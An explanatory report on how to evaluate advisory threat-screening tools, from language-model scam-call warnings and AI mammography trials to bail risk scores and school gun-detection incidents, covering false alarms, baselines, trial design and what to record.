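A tool can also flag which of its verdicts users should not rely on. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram*, describes a mammography display presented at a 2026 radiology conference. It sorts the AI's verdicts into reliable positives, reliable negatives and uncertain cases, and advises radiologists to use their own judgment on the uncertain ones.

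The hit rate was 95% with this display, 73% with standard AI and 62% without AI. The predictive value of a negative result was 95%, 71% and 66%, respectively. The comparison with unassisted reading suggests the researchers tested radiologists' decisions, not just the software's accuracy. But Hall doesn't say how many radiologists or mammograms were involved, and gives the display's hit rate as 93% rather than 95% in the article's summary.

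The figures also imply that about half of the mammograms showed cancer, far more than in ordinary screening. Specificity and AUC did not differ significantly, so it isn't clear how much the display improved radiologists' ability to distinguish cancer from healthy tissue. Some of the higher hit rate could have come from radiologists being more willing to report cancer. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, said larger reader studies are needed.

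Earlier experiments on displaying uncertainty had mixed results. Du and colleagues describe one by Fletcher and colleagues (2017), in which rings showed how likely each sonar return was to be a target. The rings did not seem to help people tell targets from noise. In another, by Neyedli and colleagues (2011), people identifying soldiers as friend or foe relied on the aid more appropriately when the likelihood information was integrated into the display than when it was shown separately.

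### Early or late warnings

During a call or chat, a tool can warn early on weak evidence or wait for more. Waiting reduces false alarms, but by then the user may already have sent money or a password.

In *It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment*, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2025) had five language models judge phone calls after every utterance. In one harmless call, an airline agent mentioned a payment for changing a flight, and the tool called it fraud. On synthetic calls, the models raised more false alarms when they judged after every utterance than when they judged the whole call at once. The harmless calls in that set deliberately contained suspicious words.

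Shen and colleagues then let the models answer "uncertain". For ERNIE, a model from Baidu, the results imply that the false alarm rate on these calls fell from about 41% to 16%, while the hit rate fell from 100% to 94%. The option also delayed warnings. In one scam call, the warning came at the tenth utterance instead of the sixth, when the caller asked for identity card details.

Frequent checks give a tool more chances to raise a false alarm. If a tool checked a call after each of 20 utterances, with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm each time, it would interrupt about 18% of harmless calls. The real figure would probably be lower because successive judgments about one call are not independent. Developers should still measure false alarms per conversation as well as per judgment.

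Xu and colleagues' test suggests that language models can often intervene in time if they intervene at all. Across their five models, 534 of 542 interventions in rental scams came before the contact asked for the application documents and fee. The larger problem was deciding when to intervene:

| Model | Scams with an intervention | Legitimate chats with an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 2% |
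| GPT-4o | 55% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 50% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 0% |

Llama 3.1 8B intervened more often in legitimate chats than in scams, so its warnings were misleading. Qwen2.5 7B raised no false alarms only because it never intervened. The test had no human users, and a real renter might ignore the milder interventions.

A tool that waits for the caller to make a particular request before warning the user needs to cover several kinds of request. In *Vishing-Tactics-Bench*, Lee, Sul and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,645 synthetic scam calls in Chinese. In about 36% of the calls where the caller tried to get the victim to move money, the caller hadn't first tried to get personal information. A tool that waited for that attempt would warn too late or not at all. Lee and colleagues also tested how well models could predict the caller's next steps, but they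 included only scam calls, so their results can't show how often a tool using these predictions would interrupt harmless ones. *Before the Warning Comes Too Late* (2026) reports useful predictions before calls end, but doesn't measure how long after the fraudulent part begins they come.

One well-timed warning may work nearly as well as continuous help. In *SCRIPTMIND*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) played 98 people a call from a fake prosecutor, having told them it might be a scam. One group received no alerts, another received a single warning when the caller asked for financial information, and throughout the call the third saw predictions of what the caller would say next.

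| Stage of the call | Average suspicion with no alert | With one warning | With continuous help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for financial information | 5.2 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| Summons for investigation | 4.4 | 5.6 | 5.7 |

The groups did not differ significantly at the three earlier stages, even though continuous help had already begun. At the two later stages, the single warning raised suspicion almost as much as continuous help did.

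The experiment measured suspicion, so it doesn't show whether more people would have hung up. Everyone also heard a scam, so it doesn't show whether either kind of help would make people suspicious of a real prosecutor. A reasonable design to test would give a mild prompt to verify the caller early on, and a strong warning only if the caller asks for money, passwords or identity documents. The test should include genuine calls that make similar requests, such as a bank checking a customer's identity.

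## Testing the tool against having no tool

An accurate tool doesn't necessarily make its users more accurate. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians, some with access to GPT-4 and some without, worked through complex written cases. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −4 to 8 percentage points. GPT-4 by itself scored 92% on the same cases. A hospital that tested only the model would have expected a much larger improvement.

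GPT-4 is an old model, and a diagnosis takes more work to check than a warning about one message. The trial also didn't measure why the physicians gained so little. But any advisory tool can lose part of its advantage because its users may ignore correct alerts, follow wrong ones and pay less attention when it gives no alert.

### The three comparisons

A full test measures how well the person does alone, how well the person does with the tool, and how well the tool does alone. Each pair informs a different decision:

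| Comparison | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|
| Person with the tool, against person alone | Whether to introduce the tool |
| Person with the tool, against tool alone | Whether to leave the decision to a person |
| Tool alone, against person alone | Whose judgement should usually prevail when they disagree |

Researchers call an improvement over the person alone *augmentation*, and an improvement over both the person alone and the tool alone *synergy*. Augmentation can be enough to justify an advisory tool when using the tool alone isn't an option, however accurate it is. For example, a phone company may not want to delete its customers' messages without asking, and a court can't let software set bail.

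The tool alone is the easiest of the three to test, since developers can run it on past cases. The no-tool baseline is harder to measure because some people have to do the task without the tool, on similar cases and over the same period.

### When a tool stops more threats than no tool

Let *h* be the tool's hit rate. Let *a* be the share of flagged threats that users avoid, *s* the share of unflagged threats that they avoid anyway, and *u* the share of threats that they avoid when they have no tool. The tool stops more threats than no tool if

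*h* × *a* + (1 − *h*) × *s* > *u*

The first term covers threats that the tool flags and users avoid, and the second covers threats that the tool misses but users avoid anyway.

Suppose people with no tool avoid 50 of the 100 scams in the message example. With the behaviour assumed earlier, people using the tool avoid more on either setting, with 68.5 avoided on the strict setting (0.7 × 85% + 0.3 × 30% = 68.5%) and 57 on the sensitive one.

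A weaker tool can be worse than none. If it flags 40 of 100 scams, and users avoid 85% of the flagged scams but only 20% of the others, they avoid 34 + 12 = 46 scams. Without the tool, they would have avoided 50, assuming they avoided half of each group. With the tool, they avoid 14 more of the flagged scams but fall for 18 more of the unflagged ones.

Rearranging the condition gives the lowest hit rate at which a tool is useful:

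*h* > (*u* − *s*) / (*a* − *s*)

The weak tool would need a hit rate above 46% to be better than no tool. If silence had no effect on users, so that *s* equalled *u*, any tool would help as long as users heeded its warnings at a rate above *u*, however few threats it flagged. The required hit rate also rises with users' skill. A group that avoids 70% of scams unaided would avoid 68.5% with the strict setting, unless their skill also raised *a* or *s*. A tool that helps ordinary phone users can therefore make a bank's fraud team do worse.

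A low *s* doesn't prove overreliance, since the scams a tool misses may also be the ones that fool people without it. The condition still holds in that case, because it compares totals.

### Counting the harmless cases that people reject

The condition leaves out genuine messages that people wrongly reject. Suppose, again with invented percentages, that people with no tool reject 2% of the 9,900 genuine messages, or 198. With the tool, they still reject 2% of the genuine messages it doesn't flag. They also reject 60% of the genuine messages that the strict setting flags and 40% of those that the sensitive setting flags, because the sensitive setting's warnings are less credible.

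| | No tool | Person with strict setting | Person with sensitive setting | Strict setting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scams avoided, of 100 | 50 | 68.5 | 57 | 70 |
| Genuine messages rejected, of 9,900 | 198 | 255 | 386 | 99 |

For each extra scam avoided compared with having no tool, users lose about 3 genuine messages with the strict setting and about 27 with the sensitive setting. If falling for a scam is 20 times as bad as losing a genuine message, the sensitive setting is worse than no tool, even though it stops seven more scams.

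This ratio differs from the one for alerts. A lost message is worse than an average false alarm, because users dismiss many false alarms in a moment.

In the last column, the phone deletes every flagged message and the user trusts everything else. This does better on both counts than advice at the same setting. Among the flagged messages, leaving the decision to users saves about 40 genuine ones but lets through 10.5 scams. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does, but the benefit of involving the user should be tested, just as the tool's is.

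A tool can also reduce wrongful rejections if users are reassured when it doesn't flag a message. If users rejected only 1% of unflagged genuine messages instead of 2%, the strict setting's total would fall from 255 to 157, below the total with no tool. In the phishing triage trial, the main benefit was fewer false alarms. But users would also be reassured about the scams the tool misses, so a design that reduces wrongful rejections this way will probably lower *s*.

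### What other tasks suggest

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and people with AI. It reported differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.23). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as with an advisory screening tool.

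The result depended heavily on who was better alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54), although the person still gained from the help. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

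| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. The experiments didn't test this hypothesis. Spotting scam messages is more like spotting fake reviews than identifying birds. If the hypothesis is right and ordinary users are worse than the tool at recognising scams, advice will probably help them, but they will also overrule some of its correct verdicts.

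The 2024 analysis mostly covered older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026) analyzed 1,955 results from 420 papers on experiments with generative AI. As in the 2024 analysis, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that also covered the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better, people alone or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35).

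AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong. The new analysis excludes simple classifiers, so it is more relevant to a tool built on a language model than to a conventional spam filter.

Neither average is a good forecast for a particular tool, because results varied greatly between experiments. Both averages also mix accuracy with other measures, such as speed and quality. The comparison with the better of the two is also slightly biased against the combination, because researchers pick the better one after the test, from results that depend partly on chance.

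A more accurate tool may not produce better decisions. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. A team that upgrades its detector should therefore repeat the comparison with people involved.

### The first generation of computer-aided mammography

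Radiologists widely adopted computer-aided detection, advisory software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, well before studies of everyday use had shown whether it helped them. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998. According to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, public health insurance covered it by 2002, and radiologists were using it for 74% of mammograms by 2008.

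Early results looked promising. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* describes a study by Freer and Ulissey in which the software detected 40 of 49 lesions and the radiologist detected 41. After the software was introduced, the number of cancers found rose by 19.5%. The share of women recalled for further tests rose from 6.5% to 7.7%, an 18% increase, so the number of cancers found per recall barely changed. The radiologist also had to reject 97.4% of the software's marks.

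Another early test, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, suggests that radiologists using the software became more willing to report cancer but hardly any better at telling it apart from healthy tissue. In the test, 19 radiologists read mammograms from 120 women, 31 of whom later turned out to have cancer. With the software, their hit rate rose from 32.2% to 42.1%, and their false alarm rate from 16.9% to 23.9%. The *d′* calculated from these figures is about 0.5 both with and without the software. The software had marked something on 82% of the healthy women's mammograms, so its marks can't have helped the radiologists much.

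Larger studies of everyday practice were more discouraging. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* describes two by Fenton and colleagues. The first used data from 1998 to 2002 and found that radiologists were less accurate overall when they used the software. The second, in 2011, found more recalls and lower specificity with the software, and no improvement in sensitivity or in the stage and size of the tumours detected.

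Neither study randomised the use of the software, so differences between clinics could explain part of the results. Other studies had different results for sensitivity. *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* cites a systematic review in which most studies found that a single radiologist detected more cancers with the software, but also recalled more women. The software had been on the market for 13 years when Fenton and colleagues' second study appeared.

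### The MASAI trial

MASAI, the Swedish trial described earlier, tested modern AI much more thoroughly. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists without AI. They then followed the women for two years to count interval cancers, which are those found between screening rounds.

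| | AI-supported | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI raised the hit rate without increasing false alarms, unlike the older software. The figures correspond to a rise in *d′* from 2.8 to 3.0, so a lower threshold alone can't explain them.

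The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the result is consistent with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial was designed to show *non-inferiority*, meaning that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than a 20% margin chosen in advance, and it did so narrowly. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer interval cancers (82 compared with 93), which is the best estimate but not a proven reduction.

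Sensitivity also needs some caution because it rises whenever screening finds more cancers, even if some of them would never have caused harm. The trial calculated it by dividing the cancers found at screening by all cancers, including interval cancers. If the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76, the additional cancers found would still have raised sensitivity from about 74% to 78%.

Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group, but that group had only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Most of the additional cancers would therefore not have appeared within two years. Some may have been dangerous cancers caught early, and others may have been overdiagnosed. As Sánchez points out, the trial didn't measure deaths or overdiagnosis, so its results can't show how many were of each kind.

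The trial also tested the AI's marks on the image only as part of a larger change in how mammograms were read. The AI gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The gain could have come from the marks, the extra attention to high-risk images, or both. No group had its mammograms read by a single radiologist without AI or by AI alone.

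Another trial came closer to a simple comparison of a person with and without a tool. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes AI-STREAM, a Korean study in which one radiologist read each mammogram. AI support raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women, with no significant change in recalls.

In another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist with AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as the standard method, and AI alone found 0.98 times as many. Both results were non-inferior. The review advises against averaging the three trials because they were designed to answer different questions. For the same reason, anyone who cites "AI in breast screening" as evidence for a particular design should be cautious.

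MASAI is still the best evidence that an advisory screening tool can improve on a strong baseline. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), notes that the trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, with fairly experienced radiologists. Scammers also adapt to detectors, so the result may not apply well to scam warnings.

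### When only some decisions reveal the outcome

In many screening tasks, the decision determines whether anyone finds out if it was right. If bank staff release a suspicious payment that turns out to be fraudulent, the customer will probably report it, and staff can count the miss. If they block the payment, they may never know whether it was genuine, so they can't count how many payments they wrongly reject.

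The same problem arises in bail decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) studied a risk score for arrested people in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge either releases an arrested person without a payment or demands cash bail. The error is visible if the judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but not if the judge demands bail from someone who wouldn't have committed one.

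They solved this by randomising which cases came with the score. Random assignment means that both groups contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released. The judge either releases these people, which researchers can observe, or demands bail from them, which is the hidden error. If one group has more correct releases, it must have fewer hidden errors, by the same amount:

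wrongful bail with advice − wrongful bail without advice = correct releases without advice − correct releases with advice

A bank could use the same method. Suppose staff see the tool's score on a random 5,000 payments and not on another 5,000. They release 4,760 payments that prove genuine in the first group and 4,700 in the second. The two groups contain about the same number of genuine payments, so the staff wrongly blocked about 60 fewer when they saw the score. The bank needs to know which released payments were fraudulent, but not which blocked ones were genuine.

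The method requires that the advice affects the outcome only through the decision. A customer who learns about the score and cancels the payment would break this rule. Advice on one case also mustn't affect decisions on others. This is harder to guarantee when the same analyst works both with and without the tool, because they may learn from its advice or become less careful. Ben-Michael and colleagues reduced the risk by using only each person's first arrest. Randomising by analyst instead of by case would avoid most of the risk, but would require more analysts.

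An analysis of 1,891 cases found no significant change in the judge's error rate when the tool's advice was provided. The advice did influence the judge, who agreed with the tool in 76% of cases after seeing its recommendation and 70% without seeing it. An evaluation that counted agreement as success would therefore have reported a benefit. The share of people who had to pay cash bail stayed at about 25%.

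The tool was harsher than the judge, recommending cash bail in about 36% of cases. It never decided cases alone, so its accuracy can only be estimated within a range. That range was narrow enough to show that the tool alone would have imposed unnecessary bail more often than the judge did. The judge was clearly preferable to the tool alone if unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. At lower ratios, including any at which the new crime is worse, the data don't show which was better.

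These are interim results from about 40% of the cases in the trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them mainly to illustrate the method. A simple risk score based on age and criminal history is also very different from a modern scam detector, so the method applies to threat screening much better than the results do.

### Tests with too many threats

Researchers often include a higher share of threats in a test than users would normally see, because a realistic mix would give them too few to study. In the early test of mammography software, 31 of the 120 cases were cancers, whereas fewer than one in 100 women has cancer at an ordinary screening.

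This can bias the comparison in both directions. Suppose researchers test the sensitive setting from the message example on a set in which half the messages are scams. About 95% of its alerts will be right, compared with 15% in daily use, so participants will probably heed more of them. About 10% of the messages it doesn't flag will be scams, compared with 0.1% in daily use, so participants may also check unflagged messages more carefully. Both *a* and *s* will then be too high, which makes the tool look better than it is.

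But *u* will probably be too high as well, because people who know they are in a scam experiment are more suspicious than people reading messages on the way to work. A high baseline makes the tool look less useful. The two biases won't necessarily cancel out, and recalculating the results for a 1% base rate isn't enough, because it corrects the number of false alarms but still assumes people behave as they did in the test.

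A field trial avoids the problem but needs a lot of messages. To distinguish a group that avoids 57% of scams from one that avoids 50%, with the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers need about 800 scams in each group. At a 1% base rate, that is 80,000 messages per group, which 50 people would receive in 80 days if each got 20 messages a day. In practice, researchers would need more people, because one person's responses tend to be similar.

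If people already avoid 98% of scams in ordinary life, the trial has to be much larger. Detecting the effect of a tool that prevents 30% of the remaining losses would take about 7,300 scams per group, or 730,000 messages. A phone company could easily run a trial of that size, but most university researchers could not.

### Misses that nobody discovers

A comparison will also overstate the hit rates of both the tool and the user if researchers investigate only the messages that at least one of them flagged, because scams that both missed will be left out of the results.

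Checking a random sample of unflagged messages helps, but it is slow at the sensitive setting, where only about one in 940 is a scam. Simulated scams take less work because the researchers already know they are scams, but they may be easier or harder to recognise than real ones.

MASAI waited and counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. This measure is imperfect because not every interval cancer was missed at screening. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the earlier images of 46 women with interval cancers. They judged that the original readers had clearly missed 17% of the cancers, that 41% had not been visible, and that the rest had left only slight signs.

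Cancers that no reader could have seen should be equally common in both groups of a randomised trial, so they don't favour either group, but they make a real difference look smaller. If 41% of the 93 interval cancers in MASAI's control group were invisible, as in the review, about 55 could have been found earlier, and 11 fewer would be a 20% reduction instead of 12%. This estimate is rough because the review used a different type of mammogram.

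Scam warnings can be tested in the same way, by comparing total losses between people randomly given the tool and people without it. Researchers then don't have to decide whether each message was a scam. But many victims never report a loss, and a warning could make people more likely to recognise and report one. These problems would affect bank records less than surveys.

### Short trials

Most experiments end before users have learned how good the tool is. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. A typical study had one session, no practice and no feedback on which answers were right, and the median number of cases was 30.

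Only 10 of the papers included feedback. With feedback, the person and the AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.12), and without it they did slightly worse (*g* = −0.17). Neither figure was clearly different from zero. The contrast was larger when the AI explained its answers, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. No experiment deliberately varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the contrast.

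Berger and colleagues conclude that the literature underestimates what people and AI can achieve together. This seems plausible for security analysts who later learn which emails were malicious. But phone users rarely get such feedback, so the experiments without it may be the better guide for them.

Short trials can also make a tool look better than it is, because alarm fatigue takes time to develop. At a 1% base rate, someone who reads 30 messages with the strict setting has a 60% chance of seeing no warning. Researchers would learn almost nothing about how people respond to warnings from a trial of that length with realistic messages. Packing the trial with warnings would expose participants to months' worth of them in an hour.

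### Skill loss and the baseline

Using the tool over a longer period may change how well people do without it. Sánchez found only one study that measured this directly. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had started using AI to detect adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

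The 19 doctors were experienced, so inexperience can't explain the drop. But the study wasn't randomised, and Sánchez lists other possible explanations, including a different mix of patients, seasonal variation and a trend unrelated to AI. Three months is also too short to tell whether a loss of skill would last. Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors might have kept their skill but paid less attention.

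The possible loss of skill has to be weighed against the benefit of using the same kind of tool. In two randomised trials that Sánchez reviews, AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8% in one and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the other. A doctor who always has the tool could lose some skill and still find more adenomas than before. The loss matters most when the tool is unavailable or misses something, since the doctor is then the only safeguard.

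Skill loss also makes it unclear which baseline to use. If people's ability to recognise scams fell by the same proportion as in the Polish study, the share they avoid without help would drop from 50% to about 39%. Users avoid 46% of scams with the weak tool described earlier, so it would look useful in a test that switched it off for a month, even though they would have avoided more scams if it had never been introduced.

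The lower baseline is the right one for deciding whether to switch the tool off tomorrow, at least until people regain their skill, and the original baseline is the right one for deciding whether to introduce the tool somewhere else. Measuring unaided performance before the launch gives the original baseline, but that figure can become outdated as scams change. A randomly chosen group that goes without the tool for the whole trial gives a baseline that reflects current scams and is unaffected by the tool.

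## Checking the tool in use and deciding whether to keep it

A tool that did well in a trial can still fail in use, for instance because its operator installed it on too few cameras or because someone acted on an alert that a colleague had already cancelled. Both happened in American schools that used Omnilert, which searches security-camera video for visible guns and sends possible sightings to people to check.

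### A gun that the cameras may not have shown

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, killing another student and then himself. Omnilert didn't detect his gun.

The district and the company explained this differently. District officials said the shooter was too far from the cameras (Musa, *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school*). The company said in a statement that the software ran on about a quarter of the school's cameras (WPLN News, *He survived the Antioch High shooting*). Only one of those was in the cafeteria, and it pointed at a different part of the room. The same camera later flagged police officers' guns.

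The two accounts suggest different remedies. If the gun was in view but too small to recognise, a sharper camera or a lower alert threshold might have helped. If it was out of view, the software had no image to score. Only more cameras or another kind of detector could have found it, and the district has since added both.

An installation's overall hit rate is the share of guns that appear on monitored cameras multiplied by the software's hit rate on those guns. If 25% of guns appeared on monitored cameras and the software recognised 90% of those (both figures are invented), the installation would detect about 23% of all guns.

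Even when a tool detects a gun, the emergency response would often come too late to prevent the first shots. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union told Musa that most shooters keep a gun hidden until shortly before they use it. Omnilert's chief executive said its system usually starts an emergency response within 20 seconds of a detection, which could help police find a shooter.

One of the injured students sued Omnilert and the installer in May 2026. According to WTVF's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company*, he alleges that the company advertised detection "before a shot is fired" and removed words such as "reliably" from its website after the shooting.

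### An alert that staff had cancelled

On 20 October 2025, Omnilert flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old holding a bag of Doritos outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | School safety staff and a police department official review the alert and cancel it |
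| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon |

Police pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed him and searched him.

The software wrongly flagged an image as showing a gun. Omnilert's reviewers also thought it showed a gun and forwarded it, a company spokesperson told The Baltimore Banner. The district's reviewers cancelled the alert within two minutes, so human oversight of the software worked, but the principal hadn't seen the cancellation.

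Maryland's inspector general for education reported on its investigation in November 2025. Fifteen people had received the notification, ten of them police, according to The Baltimore Banner. The inspector general noted that someone who enlarged the image on a phone could overlook the text message cancelling the alert. The district said it had trained administrators in person before the launch, but it gave investigators no attendance logs. The recommendations included reviewing how many people receive alerts, using Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and training staff and police twice a year. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* also reports a finding that the district loses control over an alert once police are involved.

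The inspector general also found no racial bias, reasoning that the software looks at moving objects and doesn't consider race. This is weak evidence, because software can raise more false alarms for one group without using race as an input. Comparing false alarm rates between groups would be more convincing. Allen's grandfather still believes bias played a part.

Allen and three friends whom police also handcuffed sued on 17 November 2026 (Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools*), but no court has tested their claims. The defendants include the district, the police department, the principal and Omnilert (Simpson, 2026, *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*). The students want a court to stop the county using AI gun detection until it has adequate procedures for verifying and cancelling alerts.

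Their complaint describes more than 99% of the county's alerts as false positives, according to Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article. The Baltimore Banner describes the inspector general's finding differently, saying that fewer than 1% of alerts required a call to the police. The two descriptions aren't quite the same, since an alert on a police officer's gun is correct but needs no response. The complaint also alleges that the software gave the Doritos bag a confidence of 90%. If so, that number was far above the probability that police were needed.

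Charles County, also in Maryland, sends Omnilert alerts only to its security team. Its security director reported no false positives but also described contacting parents about children playing with toy weapons. He evidently doesn't count alerts on toys, so his figure can't be compared with Baltimore County's. Sending alerts to fewer people would still have removed the step that went wrong at Kenwood.

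### A detector that a school switched off

Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania joined a pilot of a different technology, along with other districts in a group of 15 (Reese, 2025, *Hempfield Area joins Chartiers Valley in piloting AI weapon detector*). The detector, Wi-AI, looks for concealed weapons by measuring how people and objects disturb Wi-Fi signals. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reported in November that the school had switched it off because it kept mistaking binders, metal water bottles and battery packs for weapons. The developer, CurvePoint, said Hempfield was a test site, not an operational deployment.

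The school had hoped for 95% accuracy, which is a poor target when weapons are rare. If 2,000 students arrive each morning and the detector wrongly flags 5% of them, staff face about 100 false alarms a day. On a day when one student brought a weapon, a detector that never raised an alert would be 99.95% accurate but would miss the weapon.

The three cases failed at different points:

| School | The tool | Camera coverage | The chain of decisions |
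|---|---|---|---|
| Antioch | Possibly no failure, if the gun was out of view | Software on about a quarter of the cameras | No alert to act on |
| Kenwood | False alarm | No known failure | Company reviewers forwarded the image, and the principal missed the cancellation |
| Hempfield | Many false alarms | Not applicable | Staff ended the pilot before depending on the detector |

### Why finds and false alarms don't show benefit

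Detectors do find real weapons. *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety* (Blad, 2026) reports that Nashville police arrested a student in March 2026 after an AI detector identified a loaded handgun in his backpack. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) mentions a district whose system identified six real firearms.

Other counts look much worse. New York City tested walk-through scanners from another company, Evolv, in subway stations for 30 days. The scanners found 12 knives and no guns, and raised 118 false alarms, according to Gizmodo's *School's AI Gun Detector Failed to Detect Gun in Nashville School Shooting*. About 9% of the alerts were therefore real. In a seven-month pilot at a New York hospital, more than 85% of alerts were false and another 14% involved law enforcement officers.

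None of these counts shows whether a detector is worth having. New York police reported 2,749 scans in the subway test, which gives a false alarm rate of about 4.3%, but their figures don't show how many weapons the scanners missed. An ordinary metal detector might have found the same 12 knives. If the number of finds falls, people may have stopped bringing weapons, or the scanner may have stopped detecting them.

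A scanner that finds a weapon may not have prevented an attack, since many people who carry one don't plan to use it. Marlow and Marc Zimmerman, a researcher on firearm injuries, said in 2025 that no data proved gun detection software prevents school shootings. Shootings are too rare for one district to measure such an effect, but a district could randomise which entrances get a scanner and compare weapons found, searches and delays.

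### What to record

| Record | Why it is useful |
|---|---|
| Number of people or messages screened | Without it, nobody can calculate a false alarm rate |
| Each alert, with its score, threshold and software version | Shows whether errors changed after an update |
| Each response, including cancellations and when each recipient saw them | Reveals failures like the one at Kenwood |
| Confirmed threats, whether or not the tool flagged them | Needed for the hit rate |
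| Misses discovered later, and how they came to light | Shows which kinds of threat the tool misses |
| Staff time | Gives the cost of each threat found |
| Complaints from people wrongly flagged | Reveals harm that staff may not notice |

The responses need to include what happened to the person flagged, not just whether staff dismissed the alert. After the Kenwood incident, the company and the district said the technology had worked as intended. That may be true of the review, which cancelled the alert in two minutes, but armed police still handcuffed four students.

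Complaints will undercount the people harmed, because many of them never learn that a tool was involved. The Kenwood students found out only when an officer mentioned Omnilert, according to their complaint. A school can tell everyone it stops why they were stopped and how to complain. This is harder with scam warnings, because the sender of a genuine message usually doesn't know the recipient saw one. A bank could get some idea of the harm by checking whether customers have become less likely to answer its genuine messages.

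### Estimating misses

The simplest way to estimate misses is to check a random sample of unflagged cases, but the estimate is imprecise when threats are rare. In the example of 10,000 messages, the sensitive setting leaves 9,415 messages unflagged, 10 of which are scams. A random sample of 1,000 of these would contain about one scam. An analyst who found one could conclude only that the tool had missed between 1 and about 52 scams, which puts the hit rate between 63% and 99%.

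Sampling more heavily just below the threshold is usually more efficient. Suppose the 1,000 unflagged messages with the highest scores contain 8 of the 10 missed scams. An analyst who checks 800 of those and 200 of the other 8,415 will find six or seven scams for the same effort. To estimate the total, the analyst scales up each group separately:

estimated misses = scams found near the threshold × 1,000/800 + scams found elsewhere × 8,415/200

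The second sample is necessary because a new type of scam may get a very low score. It is still imprecise, since each scam found in it adds 42 to the estimate.

User reports offer another way to estimate the tool's hit rate. Suppose phone users independently report 40 scams, 36 of which the tool also flagged. The estimated hit rate is then 36/40, or 90%. Ecologists estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping in much the same way. The method assumes that users are no more likely to report the scams the tool catches than the ones it misses. They probably are, because obvious scams are easier for both users and the tool to detect, and a warning may prompt a report, so the estimate will tend to be too high.

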